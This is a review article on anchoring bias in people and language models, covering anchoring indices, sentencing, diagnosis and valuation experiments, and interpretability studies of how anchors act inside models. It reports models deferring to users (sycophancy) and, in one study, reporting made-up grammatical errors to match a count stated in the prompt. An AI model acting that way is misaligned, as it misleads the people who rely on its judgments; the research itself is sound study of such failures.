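# Anchoring in language model decisions on sentencing, diagnosis, valuation and negotiation

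## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring occurs when a person or a model sees a number or an answer, called the *anchor*, and then makes a judgment that is pulled toward it. The *anchoring effect* is the size of this shift, compared with the judgment under a different anchor or none. Psychologists have reported the effect in general-knowledge guesses, house appraisals, criminal sentences and price negotiations. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

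Anchoring in language models matters partly because some people and institutions use the models as decision support, where the output informs a decision for which a person or institution remains responsible. The case file often already contains a suggestion, such as a prosecutor's demand, a referring doctor's diagnosis, a listing price or the other side's first offer. If the model's output shifts toward that suggestion, the shift may be a mistake or a sensible use of evidence.

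### The 1974 experiment

The standard demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), who spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

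*Incorporating the Irrelevant*, a review by Chapman and Johnson (2000), reports that most later studies copy this sequence of a comparison followed by an estimate. In one study it describes, people estimated the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States, and the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 shifted their estimates as much as the plausible anchors 1905 and 1939. Warnings did not reduce the effect, and most participants denied being influenced, although their answers showed that they were.

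An anchor has the strongest effect when it could itself be the answer. Kahneman and Knetsch asked Toronto residents whether they would pay either 25 or 200 dollars to clean up some lakes. The higher anchor raised estimates of the average resident's contribution from 14 to 36 dollars, but the anchor had no reliable effect on estimates of the share of residents who would pay 100 dollars (24 against 29 percent). Arbitrary numbers may also affect what people will pay less than what they guess. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated a well-known pricing experiment and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to their abstract as quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*.

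### Why people anchor

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and moves away from it in steps, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Since a range of values usually seems plausible, people who start from a high anchor stop near the top of the range, and people who start from a low anchor stop near the bottom. Simmons and colleagues (2010) add that people often lack the motivation to keep adjusting. Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, found this kind of adjustment only from anchors that people generate themselves and know to be wrong but close, not from uncertain numbers that someone else supplies. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the model more strictly in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. If adjustment takes time, hurried people should end up closer to the anchor. Across four preregistered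 studies with 898 participants, time pressure made no detectable difference, and Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the model in its current form.

A rival explanation, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to memory. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is 3,000 miles long and recalls facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the person estimates the length. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) tested this by asking students whether a landmark such as the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a given figure, and then asking for either its height or its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates averaged 1.20 standard deviations above the mean after a high anchor and 0.55 below it after a low one. When the dimension changed,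 the gap nearly disappeared (0.20 and 0.44 below the mean). If the number had merely stayed in mind, it should have affected both kinds of estimate equally. However, the study had only 32 participants. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) reports unsuccessful attempts to reproduce another of the theory's central findings, and Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

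Anchoring is therefore a robust effect, but psychologists have not settled on its cause. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) acknowledges this before proposing another cause. Because nobody can yet say with confidence what process produces anchoring in people, a similar result in a language model does not show that the model uses a similar process.

### From repeated answers to an index

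A language model writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the answer so far, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different numbers on different runs, and many runs produce a distribution of numbers.

A language model computes its output probabilities from the prompt, so an anchor in the prompt can shift the whole distribution. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) measure this shift directly in multiple-choice questions, as a change in the model's score for the correct option relative to its score for the option that matches the anchor. Studies that look only at answers compare averages or medians over many runs. Unlike studies of people, they can test the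 same subject under a high and a low anchor without the first answer affecting the second, because the model receives each version in a separate call with no memory of the other.

The usual summary is the anchoring index. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out the method behind it. A calibration group answers without any anchor, and the experimenters then place the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. The index is

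(estimate under high anchor − estimate under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors have no effect, 1 means estimates move as far as the anchors do, and a negative value means estimates move away from the anchors. For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Many quantities, such as prices or populations, vary by multiples, and for these a logarithmic form works better:

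(ln(estimate under high anchor) − ln(estimate under low anchor)) / (ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor))

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses this form, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 66.7. If a model then estimates 110 with the high anchor and 95 with the low one, the index is ln(110/95) divided by ln(150/66.7), which is about 0.147/0.810, or 0.18.

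The plain formula also gives 0.18 here because the anchors are close together. With anchors of 10 and 10,000 and estimates of 50 and 500, however, the plain index is 0.05 and the logarithmic index is 0.33. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same form of the index. The logarithmic form also requires positive quantities, so it can't be used for values that may be zero or negative, such as Celsius temperatures or profits.

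An anchoring index doesn't show how much each anchor contributed or how the effect varied between runs. In the earlier example, the model estimated 110 with the high anchor and 95 with the low one. If it gives 108 with no anchor, the high anchor raised its estimate by only 2 while the low anchor lowered it by 13, but the index is still 0.18. Because the index averages over runs, it is 0.5 both for a model that moves halfway to the anchor every time and for one that copies the anchor on half its runs and ignores it on the rest. These two models pose quite different risks to someone who asks once and acts on the answer.

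An anchor can shift a person's estimate without changing their decision. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on probability judgments, but treatment choices did not differ between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups.

### When moving toward an anchor is correct

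An *arbitrary anchor*, such as the number from the wheel of fortune or from the dice that German legal professionals rolled in a later sentencing experiment, carries no information about the question. An *informative anchor*, such as a listing price or a colleague's diagnosis, carries some evidence about the right answer. Chapman and Johnson give two reasons for preferring arbitrary anchors in experiments. First, their influence must be a bias, since no rational use of evidence could produce it. Second, a visibly random number rules out the explanation that participants were influenced because they assumed the experimenter had a reason for mentioning it.

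That second safeguard is weaker with language models. Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel turn, while a model is only told that a number is random. Some tests omit even that statement. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave models a management decision, such as how much of a budget to allocate to a promotion. One version first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than, say, 87 percent. The test program had generated the figure, but a reader could reasonably take it as a hint about what the questioner had in mind.

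For an informative anchor the correct shift is greater than zero, and in simple cases one can calculate it. Suppose that an appraiser's own estimate of a house is 500,000, with a standard deviation of 50,000. The house has a listing price of 560,000, which the appraiser treats as a second, noisier signal of value with a standard deviation of 100,000. If both signals are unbiased, their errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The weight on the listing price is then

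50,000² / (50,000² + 100,000²) = 0.2

The listing price lies 60,000 above the appraiser's own figure, so the best estimate is 500,000 + 0.2 × 60,000 = 512,000. An appraiser who reports 512,000 has moved toward the anchor and made no error. One who reports 530,000 has given the listing price a weight of 0.5, and only the last 18,000 of that shift is anchoring bias. (Staying at 500,000 would be a mistake too, but the opposite one of neglecting evidence.)

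The same arithmetic gives a benchmark for the index. If two appraisers in this position saw listing prices of 440,000 and 560,000, their best estimates would be 488,000 and 512,000, and the index would be 24,000 / 120,000, or 0.2. The benchmark is zero only when the anchor is arbitrary. It also depends on how much whoever makes the estimate already knows. An appraiser with almost no knowledge of the area, whose own estimate has a standard deviation of 300,000, should give the same listing price a weight of 0.9. A weak model that follows a listing price closely may therefore be nearer to its own benchmark than a strong model that follows it half as closely.

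In practice, the inputs are hard to get. Sellers may list above what they expect to receive, in which case the listing price needs correcting before it is weighted. The appraiser's own figure may already draw on the listing prices of neighbouring houses, so that the two signals are not independent. For a language model, the spread of repeated answers can't stand in for the first standard deviation, because a model can give the same wrong number every time. It is therefore easier for studies with informative anchors to show that a model moved than to show that it moved too far.

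### One medical case, four changes

Three other phenomena produce results that look like anchoring. *Deference to the user*, which researchers often call sycophancy, is agreeing with an answer because the user holds it. *Confirmation bias* is searching for or interpreting evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already in mind. An *order effect* is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which the facts are presented.

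A single vignette can show the differences. A vignette is a short written case in which the experimenter changes one detail and keeps the rest the same. Suppose a 54-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, pain on one side of her chest and a slightly swollen calf. A doctor or a model must estimate the probability that she has a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung.

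| Phenomenon | What changes in the case | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A random-number generator shows 10 or 70, and the question asks whether the probability is above or below that percentage | A higher estimate after 70 than after 10 |
| Deference to the user | The user, or an equally qualified colleague outside the conversation, puts the probability at 70 percent | A larger shift when the view is the user's own |
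| Confirmation bias | The notes do or do not mention a suspected embolism, and the judge may then order tests | After the mention, more tests that could support an embolism and fewer that could point elsewhere |
| Order effect | The swollen calf comes first or last, and every fact stays the same | A different estimate for the same facts |

Deference is the easiest to confuse with a sound use of information, because a user who is a doctor has relevant knowledge. The table includes a colleague for this reason. If the colleague and the user have the same training and have seen the same patient, their opinions deserve the same weight, and any extra movement toward the user's opinion needs another explanation. The word "anchor" can add to the confusion. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies deference in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but it uses "anchor"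 to mean influential passages in the model's own reasoning, not a number given to the model.

The line between anchoring and confirmation bias is disputed even in studies of human doctors. In a Spanish experiment, a diagnosis suggested by the patient swayed physicians, which the experimenters called anchoring. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that either process could explain the result, because naming a disease also activates a hypothesis and nobody had recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand. They propose a two-by-two experiment that varies whether the cue is neutral or diagnostic and whether doctors write down their hypotheses before or after seeing it. They would also add a control group with no cue and record which tests each doctor orders.

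Their proposal to use remarks such as "you are the 47th patient today" as neutral anchors has a weakness. The Toronto and Brandenburg Gate results suggest that a number has little effect when it measures something other than the quantity being estimated, so a null result with this remark would not prove much. A random percentage, as in the table, is a fairer test. They also separate the two biases partly by mechanism, attributing anchoring to insufficient adjustment, an account that Röseler and colleagues failed to support. In the selective-accessibility account, anchoring is itself a kind of confirmatory search. It is safer to define each bias by what the experimenter varies and which responses shift as a result.

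Order effects overlap with anchoring when the early facts are numbers. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product, without suggesting a starting figure. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the gap between the two groups to anchoring on the first few multiplications.

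### What a design needs

The first step in measuring anchoring is to assign anchors to cases at random. In market data, expensive houses have high listing prices, so a model that values them highly may be responding to an extra bedroom rather than to the listing price. Random assignment rules out this explanation. A language model can also judge every case under every anchor, which removes differences between cases from the comparison, provided that each version runs in a separate call.

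A condition with no anchor shows what the estimate would have been without one. If an experiment has only high-anchor and low-anchor groups, the experimenter can detect a gap between them but cannot tell which anchor caused it, or whether either anchor moved the estimate closer to the truth.

The third requirement is to present the same number with different sources. A figure of 70 percent might come from a random-number generator, a reference work, an absent colleague or the user. If the estimate moves equally in all four versions, the model is responding to the number regardless of its worth as evidence. If the estimate moves only for the reference work and the colleague, the model is distinguishing between sources, though it may still give them the wrong weight. An additional shift only when the number comes from the user suggests deference.

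Jhang asks each of 50 factual questions without an anchor, with a high and a low number from an unrelated random-number generator, and with the same numbers attributed to a "reliable reference source". Subtracting the index for the random numbers from the index for the reference source measures how differently the model treats the two sources. This difference does not measure accuracy, because the supposedly reliable numbers are wrong by a factor of 1.5, and a model that can already answer correctly is right to ignore them. Strack and Mussweiler likewise pointed out that a person who knows the length of the Mississippi has no reason to move toward an anchor. A low index may therefore reflect an ability to answer the question instead of resistance to anchors. Jhang screened for this in advance, and three of the six model configurations could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang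 excluded their anchoring results from the formal hypothesis tests.

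## Estimation tests and studies of the model's internals

Estimation questions, such as how many trees grow in the Amazon, have little practical importance, but they are useful for studying anchoring because researchers can check the answer, choose the anchor freely and repeat the question hundreds of times. Researchers have also used them to trace how an anchor affects the computation inside a model.

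### The SynAnchors questions

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human annotators kept those that had a checkable answer and that models were unlikely to have memorised. For example, one question asks how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (about 15 centimetres), because its height would be too familiar.

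Sixty of the questions copy the two-step procedure used with people. The model first says whether, for instance, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number in the same conversation. The anchors lie between half and twice the true value. Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers under each anchor and calculated an anchoring index from the medians. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. (They put the usual index for people at 0.4 to 0.6.)

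Each of the other 40 questions is asked on its own, after a sentence containing an irrelevant number. One prompt mentions 939 socks in a drawer and then asks how many billion trees the Amazon has. Huang and colleagues compared answers to these questions with and without the extra sentence. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was significant and averaged more than 20 percent.

| Model | Index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
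|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |

The overall anchoring rate ranged from 22 percent of questions for Qwen3-235B to about 61 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model. Irrelevant numbers had far less effect on the large models than on the smallest ones.

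The scoring makes these percentages hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchors could also count as anchored. The measure for irrelevant numbers also counts shifts in either direction, and it includes ordinary variation between runs. If a model answers 100 or 150 at random, paired answers will differ by about 21 percent on average even when the extra sentence has no effect. The significance test should usually exclude such a case, but an erratic model with a very small real shift could pass both tests. If small models are more erratic, noise may explain part of their higher rates.

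### Does reasoning reduce the effect?

The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates, and Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning offers some protection, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, had an overall rate only two percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1's and a slightly lower rate on irrelevant numbers. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

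A better test varies how much reasoning the same model does. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The prompts described management decisions, and the models answered on 7- or 11-point scales. Anchors shifted the answers of all seven models in the panel, by an average of 11 to 20 percent of the scale's length compared with prompts without the anchor. The shift did not reliably shrink as the models used more reasoning tokens.

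However, Kraishan used only five anchoring questions, and some of the models reasoned only briefly. Claude averaged at most 620 reasoning tokens even when the limit was 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. The type of question may also matter. A model asked for the number of fjords in Norway can build an estimate from facts it recalls about the country. Kraishan's questions, which come from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, ask for decisions, and further reasoning may never produce a definite figure to compare with the anchor. Reasoning may therefore reduce anchoring in factual estimates but have little effect on discretionary choices, though nobody has tested this directly.

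### Known facts and invented quantities

The clearest evidence that knowledge affects anchoring comes from gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked it general-knowledge questions and matched questions about things that do not exist, such as invented commodities. Some prompts included a statement that this was a study of anchoring, and some assigned the model an agreeable or a sceptical personality.

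On general knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six combinations of announcement and personality. On invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Announcing the study slightly raised the index for these quantities. In the human research that Bose uses for comparison, the index is about 0.49, and people anchor even on subjects they know something about.

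Bose offers two explanations. The model may mechanically copy whatever number is in the prompt when it has no answer of its own. Or repeating the number may be rational, because the prompt contains no other evidence about an invented commodity. Someone with no knowledge of the subject, like the appraiser who hardly knew the area, should give an informative number a weight close to 1. An invented commodity also has no true price, so no estimate of it can be wrong.

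The plausibility of the anchor affected the model's answer at least occasionally, which counts against pure copying. On 3 to 4 percent of the invented questions, the anchor was implausibly small and the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

To separate the two explanations, Bose proposes asking questions on which the model has varying amounts of knowledge. It is hard to measure how much a model knows about a real subject, but an experimenter can invent a subject and put the knowledge in the prompt. Suppose that recent lots of an invented grain sold for 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A trader values the next lot at 300, and the trader's errors have a standard deviation of 40. By the same calculation as for the house, the trader's figure gets a weight of 0.2, and the best estimate is 220. If past prices had a standard deviation of 80, the weight would be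 0.8 and the best estimate 280. If the 300 came from a random-number generator, the best estimate would be 200 in both cases. A model that copies would answer 300 every time, while a model that weighs evidence well would give the best estimate each time.

Nobody has yet run this experiment, but Jhang's results with random numbers partly answer the question. The average index for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.04, although it was not one of the models that Jhang set aside for knowing too many of the answers. It therefore did not copy a number that the prompt described as random merely because it didn't know the exact answer. This favours the rational explanation for that model, though it probably had a rough idea of many answers. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an index of about 0.95 for the same random numbers, which looks like copying. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had small average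 indices.

Models may also follow a number when the prompt contains all the evidence they need. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with known grammatical errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two. The two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors per passage with the higher number than with the lower one, close to the difference of four between the prompts. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found a single real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated six, it reported the same error and five unfounded ones.

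This may not be anchoring, because the prompt states the number as a fact and tells the model to find that many errors. The model may be following instructions or imitating the prompt, and Yang's design cannot distinguish these possibilities. The two Gemini models barely responded to the number, but they were still inaccurate, reporting too few errors under every prompt.

### Confidence is not accuracy

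Models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate, according to Owusu and colleagues' summary of *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026).

A test of anchoring should always report the error in a model's estimates as well, because a model that is unaffected by anchors can still be inaccurate. Suppose that one model estimates that the Amazon has 100 billion trees whatever the anchor is. Its anchoring index is 0, but the figure in SynAnchors is 390 billion. Another model estimates 380 billion after a low anchor and 400 billion after a high one, so its index is positive, but it is far more accurate. A buyer who compared only their anchoring scores would choose the less accurate model.

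Confidence partly depends on post-training, the training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training can increase or decrease anchoring. In Owusu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B moved further than the original toward both low and high anchors. After a high anchor, its average answer rose by 20 percent of the range of options, compared with 13 percent for the original. Instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-8B more responsive to low anchors and less responsive to high ones.

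*AMEL* (2026) studies a related influence, the effect of earlier messages in a conversation on a model's later judgments. The effect was stronger when the model was less certain, as measured by how much its answers to each item varied before those messages were introduced. The standardised effect was 0.36 on the items with the most varied answers and still 0.15 on items where the model had always given the same answer.

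The experimenter's view of which items were ambiguous did not reliably match the model's uncertainty. The model gave a constant answer on 79 percent of the items the experimenter had labelled ambiguous.

### Tracing an anchor inside a model

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention modules bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward modules process each token separately. The intermediate results are the model's *activations*. Researchers can estimate which parts of the computation the anchor influences the output through by changing activations and observing how the output changes.

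**Activation patching** does this by restoring one activation at a time. Huang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions on which that model had shown anchoring. They first ran each prompt normally and saved the activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to selected tokens, including the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", which disturbed the output probabilities. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but put back the saved activation for one token at one layer. The importance of that token at that layer is

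D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large value means that restoring this single activation brought the output much closer to normal.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the first half of the model's 32 layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect, which further reasoning might dilute, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Later layers use information that attention has already moved from the anchor to the position where the model writes its answer, so restoring the anchor's own activation in those layers may have little effect. Many other important words in a prompt could show the same early peak. The measure also counts any change in the output probabilities, even one that doesn't move the estimate toward the anchor.

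**Attribution patching** is a faster approximation of patching each component and connection separately, which would take too long because a model has so many. Owusu and colleagues ran each question once with an anchor and once with a row of Xs in its place. For each component or connection, they multiplied the difference in activation between the two runs by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes with that activation. The score is again the model's preference for the correct option over the anchor's. If the anchor raises an activation by 0.5 and the score falls by 0.4 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is −0.2.

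The approximation can be wrong, so Owusu and colleagues checked it. They kept the highest-ranked connections as they were in the run without an anchor and replaced everything else with activations from the anchored run. They then calculated

(score with the kept connections − anchored score) / (score without anchor − anchored score)

If the score is 3 without the anchor, 1 with it and 2.6 in the mixed run, the kept connections recover 0.8 of the difference. Owusu and colleagues repeated this for increasingly large sets of connections and summarised the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high value means a small set recovers most of the difference. Their best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while methods that ranked whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend more on particular routes between components than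 on a few biased components.

The anchor's influence was concentrated in the earlier layers in Llama, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, but was strongest in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Within each model, the effects of low and high anchors depended on largely the same connections. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. In the original Qwen model, the top 5 percent of connections recovered 0.92 of the effect of a low anchor, but only 0.29 when the connections were ranked using the instruction-tuned version. A developer who found a way to suppress these connections would have to check that it still worked after any further training.

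**Log-probability attribution** measures how each part of the prompt changes the probability of each possible answer, without examining activations. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) divided prompts modelled on the United Nations experiment into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor. Each of the first three parts can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For every answer from 0 to 100 percent, he calculated the logarithm of its probability with and without the anchor in each combination, then averaged the eight differences. An average difference of 0.69 means that the anchor roughly doubles the answer's probability.

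Across six small models, the median difference between estimates under anchors of 10 and 65 was about 7 percentage points. For Tversky and Kahneman's participants, the difference was 20 points, although they answered a different question. The attribution results were less consistent. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor often raised the estimate while the anchor's measured contribution fell. This can happen because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 answers, which measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely. An estimate can rise when probability moves from low percentages to high ones, even if that average falls. A more direct test would compare the anchor's contribution to nearby answers with its contribution to distant ones. Some of the combinations are also unnatural prompts, such as a sentence saying that a roulette wheel landed on nothing.

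These studies reveal little about large commercial models. Both kinds of patching need access to a model's activations, which companies do not normally give to outside researchers. Log-probability attribution needs the probability of every candidate answer, which many commercial services do not supply. The models in all three studies had about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Llama and Qwen already differ at that size, so there is no good reason to assume a much larger model works like either.

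The studies also do not cover the way people usually use these systems. They examine the probabilities of an immediate answer, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long passage in which it may repeat, question or reject the anchor. The answer format also affects the results. When Owusu and colleagues offered nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers moved in the expected direction under both anchors on 66 percent of questions, compared with only 2 percent when there were two options.

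### What this predicts for professional tasks

If uncertainty strengthens anchoring, a suggestion should have the most influence where the model has no firm answer. If the law fixes the maximum sentence for an offence and a model has learned that figure, a wrong suggestion should not change its answer. A prosecutor's demand should have more influence on the model's sentence for a particular offender, because that sentence is a matter of discretion. Similarly, an asking price should affect a model's valuation of an unusual asset, such as a painting by a little-known artist, more than its answer about the past price of a widely traded share.

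One way to test this is to ask for each sentence or valuation many times without a suggestion, then check whether the cases with the most varied answers also shift most when a suggestion is added. The *AMEL* results are a reason to measure this variation for each model rather than rely on a professional's sense of which cases are difficult. A judge may find a case finely balanced while a model recommends 36 months every time. For informative anchors, the prediction also implies that the largest shifts may occur in the cases where it is hardest to show that a shift is an error.

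## Suggested sentences: experiments with criminal cases

A criminal statute usually sets a range of sentences, such as 3 months to 5 years for theft in Poland, and the judge chooses a figure within it. The prosecution often proposes a figure before the judge decides, and in some countries the defence does too.

Psychologists have tested many times how a prosecutor's sentencing demand affects judges and lawyers. There is far less research on language models, and the closest experiments use a dice roll or an early guilt rating instead.

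### Human judges and lawyers

The best-known experiment is in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack. German junior lawyers read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then rolled dice and wrote down the result as the prosecutor's demand in months. The experimenters had loaded the dice, so the result was always 3 or 9. The lawyers said whether this demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. The mean sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9, figures that Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, later used as a benchmark for a model. The anchoring index is

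(7.81 − 5.28) / (9 − 3) = 2.53 / 6 ≈ 0.42

The dice carried no information about the case, so the correct index is 0. Most of the lawyers seem to have known this. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of the research, reports that 79 percent of them called the demand irrelevant to their sentence.

Experience did not prevent anchoring in these studies. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years in practice also gave longer sentences after a high demand, even though the experimenters had told them the number was random. The experienced judges in Englich's studies differed from junior lawyers only in being more confident.

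*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Anchors shifted judgments by an average of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably higher in part because studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, which adds two shifts together. Both figures may be too high, since Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. They also found preliminary evidence that expertise and the relevance of the anchor influence the size of the effect, which makes Englich's conclusion about experience less certain.

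The evidence on irrelevant anchors is mixed. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, report that a street address influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges, but Glöckner and Englich (2015) found that a sentencing demand had an effect while clearly irrelevant numbers had none. The index of 0.42 therefore comes from one experiment and is not a fixed property of human judges.

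### Two demands in the same case

In a German trial, the judge hears a sentencing demand from each side. Englich argues that the defence is at a disadvantage because it speaks second. In one experiment, defence attorneys recommended longer sentences when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months rather than 12, and none said they had meant to accommodate the prosecutor. Their recommendations then influenced the judges, so part of the prosecutor's influence came through the defence.

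In *Combined Anchoring* (2021), Imhoff and Nickolaus at the University of Mainz tested whether the order of the two demands matters. They gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter file, with both sides' closing arguments and extracts from the criminal code. They varied the demands and their order, and did not ask the students whether either demand was too high or too low. All figures in the table are in months.

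| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Mean sentence, prosecution first | Mean sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands affected the sentence, regardless of which came first. In a regression on all the sentences, each additional month in the prosecution's demand added 0.29 months to the sentence, and each additional month in the defence's demand added 0.37, so the defence had at least as much influence as the prosecution. Bystranowski and colleagues, as quoted by Palo Alto University, concluded instead that a counter-demand cannot substantially reduce the effect of the first demand. The result does not fully refute Englich, because Imhoff and Nickolaus set the defence's demand themselves, so the prosecutor could not affect the sentence by influencing the defence.

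The students' sentences varied more when the demands were far apart. Demands of 105 and 75 months produced similar mean sentences to demands of 153 and 27, which have the same average. But when the prosecution went first, the standard deviation was 14 months for the closer pair and 31 for the wider one. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. The same pattern would appear if every student took a weighted average of the two demands but they used different weights.

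It is also unclear how much of this was a mistake. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that a judge may reasonably treat both lawyers as experts whose figures are informative. Lin and Li (2026), in *Bindingness or Determinacy*, studied 32,916 Chinese drunk-driving judgments and found that prosecutors' exact recommendations influenced sentences differently from recommended ranges. They suggest that prosecutors and courts have gradually reached a consensus on such cases, and that an exact recommendation then works as an anchor. If there is such a consensus, a judge can infer from the recommendation what courts usually impose, and a judge who wants to treat like cases alike has a reason to follow it.

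### The dice test on Jev

Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the dice experiment for Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev assigns a probability to each answer on a list, rather than writing text, and passes these probabilities to other software. It was given the words "Two dice were tossed, and their sum was", followed by a number from 2 to 12 and then a shoplifting case. It then rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. They collected 500 responses for each of the 11 possible sums, in random order.

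They calculated an implied sentence by weighting each answer by its probability. If Jev gave 6 months and 7 months a probability of 0.5 each, the implied sentence would be 6.5 months. The mean was 6.248 months after a sum of 3 and 6.550 months after a sum of 9. The index is

(6.550 − 6.248) / (9 − 3) = 0.302 / 6 ≈ 0.05

| | Junior lawyers | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sentence after 3 | 5.28 months | 6.248 months |
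| Mean sentence after 9 | 7.81 months | 6.550 months |
| Anchoring index | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| What the number was | The prosecutor's demand | An unrelated remark |
| Comparison question | Yes | No |
| Answers | From 1 to 12 months | Scale from 3 to 9 months |

The shift for this prompt was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.287 to 0.318 months after a correction for comparing all pairs of sums. It was small, at about nine days compared with roughly eleven weeks for the lawyers. The two experiments differ in several ways, so Jev is not necessarily eight times as resistant to anchors as the lawyers.

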